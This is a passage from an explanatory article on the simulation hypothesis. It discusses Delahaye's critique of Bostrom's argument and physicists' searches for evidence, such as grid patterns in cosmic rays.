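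They then allow for the computing power needed to simulate a convincing environment, and for simulated people who run simulations of their own. Delahaye reports that the formula can then give almost any answer, depending on the values one chooses. On assumptions he calls fairly natural, the probability that we live in a simulation is rather low. Much of the disagreement with Bostrom is about the environment. Delahaye says that a coherent world, in which people can do quantum experiments and compute trillions of digits of π, would have to be simulated in full, whereas Bostrom expects the simulators to fake most of it.

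Delahaye compares the result to the Drake equation, a formula for the number of civilizations in our galaxy, which has too many unknown inputs to settle the matter. He expects that finding credible values will take many years, if not centuries. This is a fair judgement of the formula, but he is less careful with Bostrom's original argument, which he reduces to a choice between universal self-destruction and our probably being simulated. One objection he lists is that advanced civilizations might refuse on ethical grounds to create conscious beings, but Bostrom had already included this possibility in the trilemma.

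Evidence from physics has not helped much so far. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard think the absence of any sign of alien life is strong evidence for a simulation, since a world with life on only one planet is easier to program. Delahaye asks in reply why programmers who wanted to save effort would include two trillion galaxies. The physicist Frank Wilczek makes a similar objection about protons. Deriving their properties from basic laws takes extremely complicated calculations, and he argues that a sensible designer would have chosen ingredients that were easier to compute.

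Other physicists have looked for direct traces. If the simulators divided space into a grid, high-energy cosmic rays might arrive more often from some directions than others. Zohreh Davoudi, a physicist at the University of Maryland, told Scientific American that telescopes had found no such pattern, and that finding one wouldn't prove that we are simulated, because base reality could have a grid as well. The failure to find one is only weak evidence that we aren't simulated. Bostrom points out that physicists already use improved grid methods that remove such traces from their own simulations, and he sees little reason to expect superintelligent simulators to use cruder ones.
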